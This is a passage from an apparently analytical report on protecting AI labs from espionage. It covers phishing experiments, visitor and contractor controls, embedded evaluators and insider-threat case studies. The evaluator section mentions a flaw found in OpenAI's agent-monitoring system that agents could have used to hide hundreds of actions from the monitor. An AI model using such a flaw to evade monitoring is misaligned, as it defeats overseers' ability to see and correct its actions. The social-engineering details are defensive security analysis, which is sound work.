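Outsiders can also use seduction to get information from staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that people working for foreign intelligence services have sought long-term romantic or sexual relationships to obtain information and continuous access to people who have it. They consider AI researchers easy to target this way because the community is small and often meets at social events. A partner doesn't need to ask for documents, because they can overhear calls made from home and learn which projects are going badly. An adversary can also use an affair for blackmail, but the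 relationship alone may provide enough information, and the employee may never learn that it was false.

### Impersonation

An impersonator saves time by exploiting the trust an employee already has in someone else, such as a manager or the IT help desk. The most common form of impersonation is phishing, in which the attacker sends a message that appears to come from a legitimate sender, usually to make the recipient click a link or enter a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one recipient.

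The same deception works by telephone, where the caller can answer doubts as they arise. Software can also imitate a person's voice from recordings, so a familiar voice is weak evidence of who is calling. Many senior researchers have hours of talks and interviews online that could be used for this.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say AI labs' systems are so complex that impersonators can easily invent a plausible reason for requesting technical information. The researchers say remote work also helps impersonators, because employees can't walk over to a colleague and ask whether they sent an email.

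### Why AI researchers are exposed

The openness that labs have kept from university research also helps outsiders, because AI researchers are used to answering each other's technical questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this culture makes researchers more receptive to requests presented as professional interest.

Researchers may also not know which technical details are secret. A lab may publish a method but withhold the settings that made it work or the versions that failed. Someone who has worked on the method for a year may no longer remember which details came from the paper and which from internal meetings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect even a lab at ISL1, their lowest level of defence, to have staff sign non-disclosure agreements that explicitly cover algorithmic insights. Such an agreement gives the lab legal grounds to act after a leak, but it can't help a researcher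 at a poster session decide whether a given detail is covered. A short list of what staff may and may not say about each project would be more useful, although the list itself would interest a spy.

### What labs tell their staff

According to the Wall Street Journal's account of OpenAI's staff training, published in Mint in October 2026 and based on people familiar with the matter, company leaders have warned that outsiders might offer employees money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them. Staff also hear a story about spies who tried to seduce an American diplomat in Russia. A blond woman came to his hotel room with champagne, and after he turned her away, the spies tried a redheaded woman and then a young man. OpenAI employees understood that something similar could happen to them.

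OpenAI also tells staff to take several everyday precautions:

- They should avoid wearing the company's logo outside the office.
- On public transport, they should use screen protectors that prevent other passengers from reading their screens.
- They should wipe whiteboards after use, in case an adversary has compromised kitchen or cleaning staff.

Employees receive frequent reminders, some of them through the messaging service Slack. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about outsiders.

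The precautions can protect information even when employees suspect no one. Wiping a whiteboard keeps its contents from a cleaner, and wearing a plain jacket makes an employee harder to pick out in a cafe. The stories help only if an employee recognises an approach while it is happening. The Journal gives no figures on how often OpenAI's staff have done so.

### Experiments with AI-written phishing

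Phishing is the easiest of these methods to measure, because a researcher can count clicks. Czybik and colleagues added their experiment to the German university's existing awareness training. They told staff an exercise was coming but gave no dates, and began sending the emails a week later. They generated the AI-personalised messages with freely available language models on their own machines. For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote 100 personalised messages by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

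| Type of message | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues divide by messages sent for the first rate, which gives 10.0 per cent, but by messages delivered for the other three. They conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate.

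That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Everyone who received a personalised message had some public information online, while most recipients of generic messages had none, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Among the roughly 600 people who had public information but received generic messages, about 7 per cent clicked on the AI-written message and about 5 per cent on the human-written one. Among people with public information, then, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

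The human's advantage looks real despite the small sample. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the human click rate runs from about 17 to 34 per cent, well above the AI's 10 per cent. Heiding and colleagues found no gap. They divided 101 participants into four groups, and 54 per cent clicked on messages from human experts, the same share as for fully automated AI messages. The figure was 56 per cent for AI messages that a human had helped with and 12 per cent for ordinary scam emails. But with about 25 people per group, the study could have missed a sizeable difference between humans and AI. Czybik and colleagues did not try to find the best model or prompt, and regard their result as a lower bound on what AI can do.

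An AI-personalised message cost about three cents, which matters most to criminals who write to thousands of people. A spy interested in one lab could afford to have a person write every message. Writing to 300 researchers at seven minutes each would take 35 hours, and even an OC2 attacker has several weeks. The click rate for human-written messages therefore matters more to a lab that expects targeted espionage.

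Staff with the longest profiles of public information were the least likely to click on the AI-personalised message. Of these staff, 6.3 per cent clicked, compared with more than 12 per cent of those with short or medium profiles. Perhaps prominent people are more wary, or perhaps the models used long profiles poorly. The result offers little reassurance to well-known AI researchers, because a human writer might use the extra material better.

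*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) helps explain why personalised messages work. Participants rated emails that AI had written using public social media data. They found an email less suspicious the more personal it was (a correlation of −0.49) and the more credible its sender seemed (−0.44). They knew they were judging emails, so the ratings do not show how many would have clicked at work.

### Whether training protects staff

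The best test of awareness training is an eight-month experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system, which Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). The organisation randomly assigned the employees to five groups of about 3,950 and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. Employees who clicked on a link saw a training page if they were in one of four groups, or an error page if they were in the control group. The training page was either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

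On average, the click rate among trained employees was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 per cent. By the end of the study, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once.

Training would do little to stop an attacker who needs only one victim. The click rate for an email imitating a document-signing service was 11.1 per cent in the control group and about 10 per cent among trained employees. If an attacker sent it to a team of 20 and each person's decision was independent, the chance of at least one click would be about 90 per cent without training and 88 per cent with it.

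Ho and colleagues found two reasons for the small effect. Only people who clicked saw a training page, which in a typical exercise meant about a tenth of the staff. Most of them ignored it, and more than half of all training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive session had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than those who received one without finishing it. But employees chose whether to finish, so those who did may already have been more careful. Each additional static session an employee completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of clicking.

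The annual security course did no better. UC San Diego Health's employees had to take it at different times of the year, so the researchers could compare those who had just completed it with those who had completed it months earlier. They found no significant difference in how often the two groups clicked.

Other research is more favourable to training. Ho and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which volunteers became better at spotting false emails, and a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, which found fewer security incidents at those that spent more time on training. But the volunteers had agreed to pay attention, for 15 minutes in one study, and organisations that invest in training may also have better technical defences. Large randomised trials in workplaces have found small benefits, no benefit, or slight harm.

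One of the smaller trials suggests that much of the benefit of phishing training comes from reminders, since employees who had received the training did no better than those who had received only emails warning of consequences if they failed again. Reminders wear off quickly, however. CREST's *The A to Z of Information Elicitation*, a summary of research from a British centre for security studies, reports that information campaigns against telephone deception work after one week but not after two. If these findings apply to OpenAI's staff, its frequent Slack messages make more sense than an annual course.

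The phishing trials may not apply well to elicitation of AI researchers. They tested hospital employees, and a click takes less than a second, whereas elicitation can last for months and give the target time to think. Nobody in the trials tried to draw a secret out of an employee in conversation, so the results cannot show whether the playground story helps. They do show that a lab should not count on training to stop phishing.

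### Other defences

The strongest defences work even when an employee is deceived. Many companies require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that slightly more advanced social engineering can defeat the most common versions. An employee who enters a password on a fake website, for example, will often enter the code too. Phishing-resistant login uses a physical security key or a passkey stored on the device, which works only with the real website's address, so a fake site receives nothing an attacker can use. The remaining weak point is the help desk, because a caller who persuades staff to register a new key can log in without the old one.

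Call-back verification closes this gap and also protects against cloned voices. The employee hangs up and calls the colleague back on a number from the company directory, never one the caller supplied. A lab could require this for every request to reset a login, grant access or send a sensitive file. The rule must cover senior people too, because an impostor will exploit the fact that a junior employee may not dare to question an impatient executive. Calling back does not help if the attacker controls the colleague's real telephone.

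Neither measure helps against elicitation, because the employee chooses to speak and no system grants access. A lab can limit what each person knows and make sure it hears about approaches early. Suppose an adversary approaches ten employees and, to take an invented figure, each has a 20 per cent chance of finding the conversation odd and reporting it. If these chances are independent, the security team will receive at least one report 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^10), so even a low reporting rate is useful against an adversary who makes many attempts. The team can use a single report to warn the other nine, and several vague reports may reveal a pattern that no employee could see alone.

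Employees will report their mistakes only if it is safe to do so. UC San Diego Health promised its staff that their results in the phishing exercises would not affect their employment. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect both awareness training and a way to report security concerns without fear of reprisal.

BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of Czybik's team work, advises assuming that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and applying existing containment measures more rigorously. Prompt reporting also helps, because a security team that hears about a click within minutes can lock the account before the attacker has much time to use it.

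## Visitors, delegations and contractors on the premises

AI labs invite many people into their buildings, including officials, investors, job candidates, academics, repair crews and, since 2026, outside safety evaluators. A guest can read a whiteboard, overhear a conversation or leave a microphone behind. The FBI warns in a brochure for companies that even a building's layout may be valuable to a competitor.

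Much of the official American advice on visits concerns foreigners, and DCSA's checklist, for example, covers only foreign visitors. An AI lab has reason to apply the same precautions to every outsider, because a domestic rival can send a visitor and a foreign intelligence service can recruit a local citizen.

### Before the visit

A host needs to know who proposed the visit, whom the visitors represent and why they have to come in person. The FBI lists repeated visits as a warning sign, along with a request for a less sensitive or commercial tour after the host has turned down a sensitive one. If the second request goes to a different department, staff may not connect it with the first, so a lab needs one company-wide register of visit requests.

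A lab should get visitors' names early enough to check them. DCSA expects companies to send it the names and other identifying details of foreign visitors before the visit. A lab that does no classified work has to do most of the checking itself by confirming that each person exists, works for the organisation they claim to represent, and has a job that fits the purpose of the visit. Florida International University, in its guidance *Inviting International Visitors*, similarly asks hosts to contact its international office well in advance so that the office can screen delegations.

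A late substitution defeats advance screening because the lab has screened somebody else. The FBI counts last-minute additions and changes to the visitor list as a warning sign, though many have innocent causes, such as flight problems or illness. The simplest rule is that anyone who isn't on the list comes back another day. Hosts find this embarrassing when a delegation has flown in from abroad, so it helps to state the rule in the invitation so that visitors know it before they reach the receptionist.

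Reception also has to confirm that each visitor is the person on the list. NPSA's *People risks for owners* (2023), British guidance for companies that run data centres, advises staff who check visitors' documents to watch for forgeries.

### During the visit

Badges let employees recognise a guest who has left the group. The FBI treats it as suspicious when visitors wear their badge improperly, claim to have forgotten it, photograph it or keep it. A photograph could help someone copy the badge, so visitor badges should look different from staff badges and should not open any doors.

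The number of escorts matters because groups split up. In one case in the FBI's brochure, foreign visitors fanned out and photographed everything they could. Some also dipped their ties in chemical solutions to collect samples of the product. The FBI asks for enough escorts to control the group but gives no ratio. If one person in a group of eight needs the toilet, a single escort cannot stay with both that person and the rest. Two escorts can, but a group that splits three ways needs three. Escorts also need the authority to end a tour, even when the guests are important and the chief executive is with them.

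DCSA tells hosts to review the visitors' route for anything sensitive they could see or overhear. In an AI lab, that might include whiteboards, the progress charts of a training run, and project names on doors or meeting-room screens. Whiteboards change daily, so someone should walk the route shortly before the visitors arrive. The FBI also advises telling employees when visitors will be in their area, so employees can cover their work.

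Collecting phones at reception helps but cannot keep every camera out. The FBI says it may be nearly impossible to exclude recorders disguised as pens, sunglasses, buttons or key fobs. In another FBI case, a visitor pretended to read a text message while photographing a secret device, and engineers used the pictures to build a similar product. It is safer to plan the route as if someone in the group will be recording. DCSA bars foreign visitors from using computer systems unsupervised, plugging in removable drives or installing software.

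Some visitors ask about matters outside the agreed subject. One visitor may put the same question to several employees, or several visitors may ask variations of it, a technique security trainers call peppering. DCSA recommends preparing standard responses to sensitive questions and briefing everyone involved on what they may discuss. If all the employees give the same answer, the visitors learn nothing by comparing answers. Improvised refusals can give information away, since an engineer who talks freely about last year's training method but falls silent about this year's has disclosed that it changed. An FBI security briefing (2011) suggests that hosts without a prepared answer give publicly known information, reply with a question, or ask "Why?"

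The FBI's warning signs include a visitor using an internal project's acronym without any reason to know it. This deserves particular attention because it may mean that someone has already leaked information.

A visitor's gift can remain a threat after the visit because it may contain a listening device or malware. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden plaque of the Great Seal of the United States. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount, it contained a listening device that worked when someone outside beamed radio energy at it. American intelligence did not discover the device until 1952. They also describe an attack on scientists who had attended a conference in Houston and received CD-ROMs of the proceedings by post. The discs carried malware from a hacking group called the Equation Group. A lab can let employees accept gifts but keep the gifts out of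 meeting rooms and away from its computers.

### After the visit

DCSA asks hosts to debrief every escort and employee involved and report anything questionable. Debriefing everyone lets the host connect separate observations, such as a wrong turn that one escort noticed and a strange question that another heard.

A single warning sign proves little, because most people who wander off or ask too much are lost or curious. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 of a lab's 1,000 visitors in a year are spies, and that 60 per cent of spies and 10 per cent of innocent visitors show a particular sign. The lab would then flag 3 spies and about 100 innocent people, so only about 3 per cent of those flagged would be spies. Requiring two independent signs with these rates would raise the share to about 15 per cent, but the lab would miss most of the spies. The same problem arises whenever spies are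 rare. An escort should therefore correct the behaviour and report it without accusing anyone. The FBI likewise tells employees to let security staff decide whether an incident was innocent.

Contact may continue for months after a visit. The FBI warns about former visitors who ask for favours, send questionnaires, tell an employee not to worry about security, or invite an employee to lecture or receive an award at their company overseas. Employees should know before the visit whether they may reply to such messages and whom to tell.

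### Delegations, investors and job candidates

Official delegations are hard to refuse because a lab may need the government's permission to build a data centre or sell its products. They can also include people whose role is unclear. The FBI describes supposedly commercial visits where an embassy official joins the group and tries to hide their position. A lab can usually satisfy a delegation without taking it near any research. For example, a minister can discuss investment or regulation in a conference room beside reception.

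Investors have a better reason to ask for secrets, because they want to know what they are paying for, and a lab that needs the money has a reason to answer. The FBI describes a scheme in which a company persuades a bidder to hand over large amounts of technical data and then cancels the contract. Someone posing as an investor could obtain data in a similar way during due diligence, the examination of a business before a deal. A lab can limit its losses by releasing information in stages, starting with its accounts and withholding technical details until the investor has made a binding commitment. An independent expert could also examine the technology and tell the investor only whether the lab's claims are true.

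A real investment can also be a threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe organisational leverage attacks, in which an adversary makes investments or grants that look innocent and later uses them to force access. A lab that has spent the first payment and needs the second may find it hard to refuse a request for a technical briefing. The investor may also have acquired a board seat or a contractual right to information, so the lab may even be legally obliged to cooperate. A lab can prevent this before signing by finding out who ultimately owns the investor and excluding technical secrets from its rights to information. In a related case, RAND's 2024 report cites the US Department of Justice's accusation that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, used legitimate business relationships to steal trade secrets.

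Job candidates may spend a whole day in the building, and interviewers' questions may reveal which problems the lab is stuck on. The lab can prevent most of this exposure by holding interviews away from the research floors and using problems from published work. These measures do not help if the lab hires an impostor, which is a matter for vetting.

### Suppliers and front companies

A front company is a business that an adversary sets up or controls to hide its own role. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues associate complex front operations mainly with adversaries at OC4 and OC5, the two classes that cover state operations. Such a front might offer supplies, consulting, investment or a takeover. It might also propose a joint research project on behalf of a nonexistent university, or organise a conference to gather information from the speakers.

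Fronts are effective because they pass the lab's ordinary checks. The contract is valid, the workers do the job, and their badges are real. In 2004 agents of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service posed as aid workers renovating government offices in Dili, the capital of East Timor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the agents planted listening devices in the cabinet room while the two countries were negotiating over oil. The East Timorese government had no obvious reason to suspect people repairing its offices.

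A lab can look into a supplier's owners, history and other customers, and ask why an unknown firm has offered an unusually low price. A patient state can build a convincing history, though, so the lab should also limit what each supplier can reach. A firm that maintains the air conditioning needs access to the machinery but not to the internal network. Honest suppliers are also a risk if somebody compromises them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count cloud providers, messaging services, security tools that can read the code, and consultants with access to technical systems among the relevant vendors.

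### Cleaners, maintenance staff and visiting researchers

Cleaners often work when the offices are empty, and nobody is surprised to see them at any desk. Attackers exploited this at Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, by posing as janitors and installing keyloggers, which record what people type even on computers with passwords and encrypted disks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the case as an example of direct physical access.

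NPSA recommends using the same personnel security measures for contractors as for employees. Where that is impossible, it asks for a risk assessment and alternative measures. It gives several reasons why contractors may pose a higher risk:

- A company in a hurry may skip the screening, especially for a short contract.
- Irregular income can give a contractor a financial motive.
- A contractor may work for competitors at the same time or one after another.
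- Repeated extensions can keep a contractor in the building for years with little or no further screening.

Contractors who also work for competitors are a particular concern for AI labs, many of which have offices in the same few cities and may use the same cleaning, catering or security firms. A lab could ask for a fixed team that serves no other AI company, though the contract would probably cost more. Daytime cleaning is a cheaper precaution, because the staff who work in a room can keep watch while the cleaner is there. In the most sensitive rooms, employees could do the cleaning themselves.

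Access is harder to control in a data centre where a lab rents space, because the lab does not choose everybody who works there. According to NPSA, operators often have relatively few employees on site, alongside other clients' engineers and third-party guards, cleaners and maintenance workers. NPSA advises customers to seek assurance that the operator screens prospective employees who may gain access to critical assets. A lab should seek the same assurance about contractors.

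Visiting researchers stay long enough to become insiders. They make friends, learn who knows what and may need access to computers. The US Department of Commerce widened its own rules on foreign access beyond visitor control to cover access to both buildings and computer systems. For long visits and joint ventures, the FBI recommends a signed agreement on security rules, stand-alone computers instead of networked ones, and regular computer audits. It also suggests periodic interviews with the employees who see the visitors most.

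A stand-alone computer may be impractical for a visiting AI researcher, who needs data and large numbers of chips. A lab could instead give the visitor a separate account with its own allocation of computing power and only the code the project needs. Visitors can also pose non-technical risks. In one case in the FBI's brochure, visitors from a partner university photographed every item in a laboratory without approval, and its director eventually realised that only his side was sharing information.

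The end of a long visit needs as much care as the beginning. The FBI says that when one joint venture ended, three of the partner's employees tried to carry out proprietary information in boxes labelled as personal belongings. It advises changing the passwords, locks and access controls that long-term visitors used, and telling staff what they may still discuss with those visitors.

### Embedded outside evaluators

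In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI labs, and OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Leading AI companies then signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Such evaluators may examine a lab's defences as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers outside assessment of both safety and security practices.

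The usual warning signs don't help a lab spot a malicious evaluator, because asking awkward questions, seeking network access and talking to many employees are all part of an evaluator's job. The lab has to rely on controlling whom it admits, which systems they can reach and what they can take away.

OpenAI tried a restrictive arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that someone accompanied them on site and that they worked on OpenAI devices, which never left the building. They still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds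 of actions from the monitor. Close supervision therefore did not prevent useful work, at least on a narrow subject over three weeks.

Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

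Labs fear that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, based on people familiar with the talks, describes two precautions under discussion. Lab employees would observe the evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time. However, employees may be less candid with an evaluator while a colleague is listening. A ban on simultaneous work would not stop an evaluator from moving to a rival the following month, and colleagues from the same evaluation organization could still talk to each other while placed at different labs. An organization can take on work with rival labs in quick succession. METR's *Updates* shows that it published the results of a three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 and began work at OpenAI in July.

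Limits on publication keep sensitive information from the public, but the evaluators who saw it still know it. Anthropic, for example, can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture from its reports. Reuters also notes that information a lab considers crucial intellectual property can be relevant to judging a model's risk. Strict redaction may therefore also hide a danger from the public.

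An adversary might prefer to attack the evaluator's systems. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators' findings would be valuable to an attacker because they describe weaknesses in a lab's defences. After the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while the public saw only a broad summary. Keeping notes and drafts on the lab's devices, as OpenAI did, leaves less for an attacker to find on the evaluator's systems.

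Evaluators with employee-level access should go through the same screening, monitoring and departure procedures as employees. But a lab that decides who passes the screening could use it to exclude its critics. Written criteria, agreed with the evaluator in advance, would make that harder. Commercial ties also affect independence. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, is a subsidiary of Accenture, with which Anthropic already runs a joint business group.

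### Protecting rooms and screens

Escorts and contracts are easier to enforce if the building keeps most guests away from secrets. Zoning divides it into areas with different rules for people and devices. A lab might use four zones:

| Zone | Examples | Who may enter | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Reception, event space | Anyone with an appointment | Personal devices allowed |
| Meeting | Interview and conference rooms | Named guests with a host | Personal devices by agreement |
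| Work | Ordinary offices | Employees, screened contractors, escorted guests | Guests store theirs at reception |
| Restricted | Rooms for the most sensitive research | People on a named list | Lab devices only |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL4, the level of defence intended against ordinary state operations, to include areas free of outside devices, where people leave phones, laptops and wearables in storage before entering. They also expect employees and visitors to be screened as they leave, for example with bag inspections or walk-through detectors, which can find a drive or a printout but not an idea somebody has memorised.

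A clean-desk policy comes earlier, at ISL3. Staff lock away papers, notebooks and drives when they are not using them, and leave nothing sensitive on conference-room whiteboards. A 2016 trial of visual hacking by the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, suggests why this matters. At companies in eight countries, testers captured information just by looking at it in 91 per cent of attempts, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that 49 per cent of attempts took less than 15 minutes.

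3M, which sells privacy filters for screens, sponsored the trial and so had an interest in a high figure. The companies were not AI labs, and the testers counted many kinds of sensitive business information, most of it surely less valuable than a training method. The 91 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a visitor would learn an algorithmic insight, but it is better evidence that office workers leave sensitive material in view.

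Someone outside the building may also be able to see in. In 1980, US drug enforcement agents used a telescope to read labels on containers in an apartment across the street. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects that vibrate with the sound, such as a crisp packet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a lab at ISL3 to block views into sensitive rooms with films, blinds or partitions, or to remove the windows. At ISL4, they add acoustically isolated rooms, masking noise at the windows, and filters for screens that passers-by might see.

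A hidden microphone may come in with a guest, a contractor or an employee, as the recording device discovered at OpenAI in October 2026 showed. Attackers can also listen through a room's own equipment. In 2018 researchers disclosed flaws in Crestron touch panels, then common in conference rooms, that attackers could have used for covert monitoring. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect labs to scan their networks for unregistered devices and use radio sensors to look for unusual transmissions. The network scan would miss a registered panel that an attacker has taken over. Both checks would miss a recorder that stores sound without transmitting, or a device like the Great Seal bug when nobody is beaming radio energy at it. Sweeps for hidden devices should therefore include a physical search of furniture, fittings and gifts.

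How long a device goes undetected depends on how often the lab sweeps for it and how good the sweeps are. Suppose a lab sweeps a room every 90 days, and each sweep has a 50 per cent chance of finding the device. Finding it takes two sweeps on average, so a device planted at a random time will operate for an average of about 135 days (45 until the first sweep and 90 more until the second). Monthly sweeps of the same quality would reduce this to 45 days. A lab can also sweep just before an important meeting and keep the room locked until the meeting starts.

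### The cost of physical protection

RAND's specialists disagreed about soundproof and shielded rooms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the dispute over costly measures in general was about whether the benefits justified the costs in a particular organisation. Generally, neither side denied the need for strong security or its costs.

Whether a lab needs shielded rooms depends largely on the adversary. RAND rated eavesdropping as much more feasible for ordinary state operations than for criminal groups, so a lab probably needs the rooms if it expects a state to listen, but not if it aims to stop only criminals. A lab that builds them would still waste its money if researchers discussed the same secrets at lunch. It also has to decide early, because shielding and other changes to buildings take a long time.

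Visitor controls are easier to justify because they mostly affect people who are in the building for a few hours. But academics may stay away from a lab that treats them as suspects, and a strict host would interrupt the informal conversations that researchers value. Moving meetings to rooms near reception preserves most of those conversations. A lab can test its rules with a simulated delegation.

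Restrictions on employees take up more time than restrictions on visitors because they apply every day. If 200 researchers each spend ten minutes a day storing and collecting their phones, together they lose about 33 hours a day, or roughly four people's working days. If only the 20 who use a restricted room have to do this, they lose a little over three hours.

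## How insiders arise and what the known cases show

An insider already has much of what an outsider must work to get, including a badge, a login and colleagues who will answer questions. People misuse this access for different reasons, and a defence that stops one kind of insider may do nothing to stop another.

### Four kinds of insider

A careless insider causes harm without meaning to. In 2023, engineers at Samsung pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to get help with their work, and Samsung then banned such tools on its devices. Clear rules and software that blocks risky uploads are more useful here than the threat of prosecution, which does little to deter people who don't realise they are leaking anything.

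A self-motivated insider decides to steal or sabotage without any approach from outside. The motive may be money, revenge, a political cause or a better position in the next job. A lab that looks only for contact with foreign agents may miss this person, who might not contact anyone until after taking the files.

A recruited insider joins the lab in good faith and later starts working for someone else, who may offer money, appeal to the employee's loyalties or make threats. An employee who gives in to threats is also a victim, though still a security risk.

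A placed insider takes the job to steal. A state might send a trained officer, or ask a well-qualified engineer to apply under their own name. Vetting before hiring is the main defence against placed insiders, but it can't identify someone who is honest when hired and decides to steal years later.

One kind of insider can also become another. An employee who copies files as a souvenir of their work may later find a buyer for them, and someone who leaks a secret by accident may face blackmail over it.

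### Bribery, persuasion and extortion

Intelligence officers traditionally sum up the reasons people agree to spy as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Burkett (2013), in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, considers this list too simple. He draws on psychological research into influence, which shows, for example, that people feel obliged to return favours and to act consistently with earlier commitments. A recruiter can use both tendencies by giving an employee a gift and asking for something harmless before making a serious request, since by then the employee has accepted something and helped once.

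High pay makes bribery more expensive but does not prevent it. The OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder earned $385,000 a year and received a $2.2 million share grant when he joined, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. A Twitter employee who worked secretly for Saudi Arabia received about $300,000 and a watch, which is less than the engineer's salary for one year. But RAND's OC4 class assumes a budget of up to $10 million for one operation, so a state could outbid an AI lab if it wanted one person's help enough.

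Shares that an employee receives in stages also discourage theft, because an employee who is dismissed usually loses the shares still to come. This incentive weakens as the last shares arrive, when the employee may also start thinking about leaving.

Extortion works only if the employee thinks giving in will do them less harm than telling the employer. A lab can make reporting safer by promising that nobody who reports a threat will lose their job over the debt, affair or earlier mistake behind it. This promise does not help an employee whose relatives live under the government making the threat, because the lab cannot protect family abroad. It can still involve law enforcement and limit that employee's access.

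### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe how a trusted employee becomes a hostile one. Their account has four elements, and the risk grows as they accumulate:

- Predisposition: the person already had a vulnerability on joining, such as a history of breaking rules, serious difficulty in getting on with others, or risky personal contacts.
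- Stress: something goes wrong in the person's private life, work or finances.
- Concerning behaviour: the person starts to act in ways that others can notice, such as quarrelling, breaking security rules or hiding foreign travel.
- Poor organisational response: managers ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or punish it in a way that makes the person angrier.

Suppose a researcher who has always resented rules loses credit for an important result. He starts arguing with colleagues and opening documents from projects that aren't his. If his manager ignores this, he learns that nobody is checking. If the company then dismisses him abruptly but leaves his account open for a day, it gives him a grievance and an opportunity to act on it. A manager who spoke to him early about the lost credit might have stopped the escalation.

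The last element is the most useful to an employer because it is the only one the employer controls. It also means a harsh security programme can create the hostility it is meant to detect.

The account has two weaknesses as a predictor of who will steal. Investigators who already know someone was a spy will look for stress and bad behaviour in that person's past, and most people's pasts contain some of both. Studies of known insiders also rarely include comparable employees who did nothing wrong. Shaw and Sellers accept that most people with these risk factors never commit a hostile act.

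Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in a joint study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders. About 80 per cent of the saboteurs had behaved in a concerning way at work beforehand. How useful that is as a warning sign depends on how many honest employees behave the same way. If 20 per cent do, the behaviour multiplies the odds that someone is a saboteur by four. If 60 per cent do, it raises the odds by only a third. The study had no comparison group of honest employees, so it cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

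### What the case collections show

The best-known British figures come from the *CPNI Insider Data Collection Study* (2013), by NPSA's predecessor. It analysed about 120 cases from the public and private sectors:

- In 76 per cent of cases the insider started the activity on their own initiative after joining, while 6 per cent involved deliberate infiltration.
- Permanent staff carried out 88 per cent of the acts, contractors 7 per cent, and agency or temporary staff 5 per cent.
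- Financial gain was the main motive in 47 per cent of cases and ideology in 20 per cent.
- The activity lasted less than six months in 41 per cent of cases and more than five years in 11 per cent.

If these proportions hold for AI labs, a lab that spends its whole personnel security budget on screening applicants will miss most insiders, because most of them had no plan to steal when they applied. The figure for contractors is harder to use without knowing their share of the workforce. It would suggest that contractors are safer than employees if that share was 20 per cent, and more dangerous if it was 2 per cent.

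CERT's collection is larger and mostly American. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) describes two patterns found in 48 of its cases. "Entitled independents" took work they had helped create and felt was theirs. "Ambitious leaders" wanted more than their own work, often for a new business or a foreign organisation, and sometimes persuaded colleagues to help. Many thieves took material shortly before they left, so a lab has good reason to review recent downloads when someone resigns.

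Both collections contain only cases that someone discovered and was willing to share. An insider trained and placed by a state is probably harder to catch than an accountant who steals for money, so the true share of infiltration could be well above 6 per cent. Companies may also settle quietly with a thief rather than tell customers and investors about the theft. Many of CERT's cases come from court records, which over-represent thefts that left enough evidence to prosecute.

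Neither collection can show how likely an individual employee is to steal, because that would require knowing how many employees in comparable jobs stole and how many did not.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer on its supercomputing data centres, which gave him legitimate access to confidential designs. He began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to the indictment as reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. By April 2023 he had copied more than 2,000 pages. They included designs for Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The seven categories of trade secret in the case did not include model weights.

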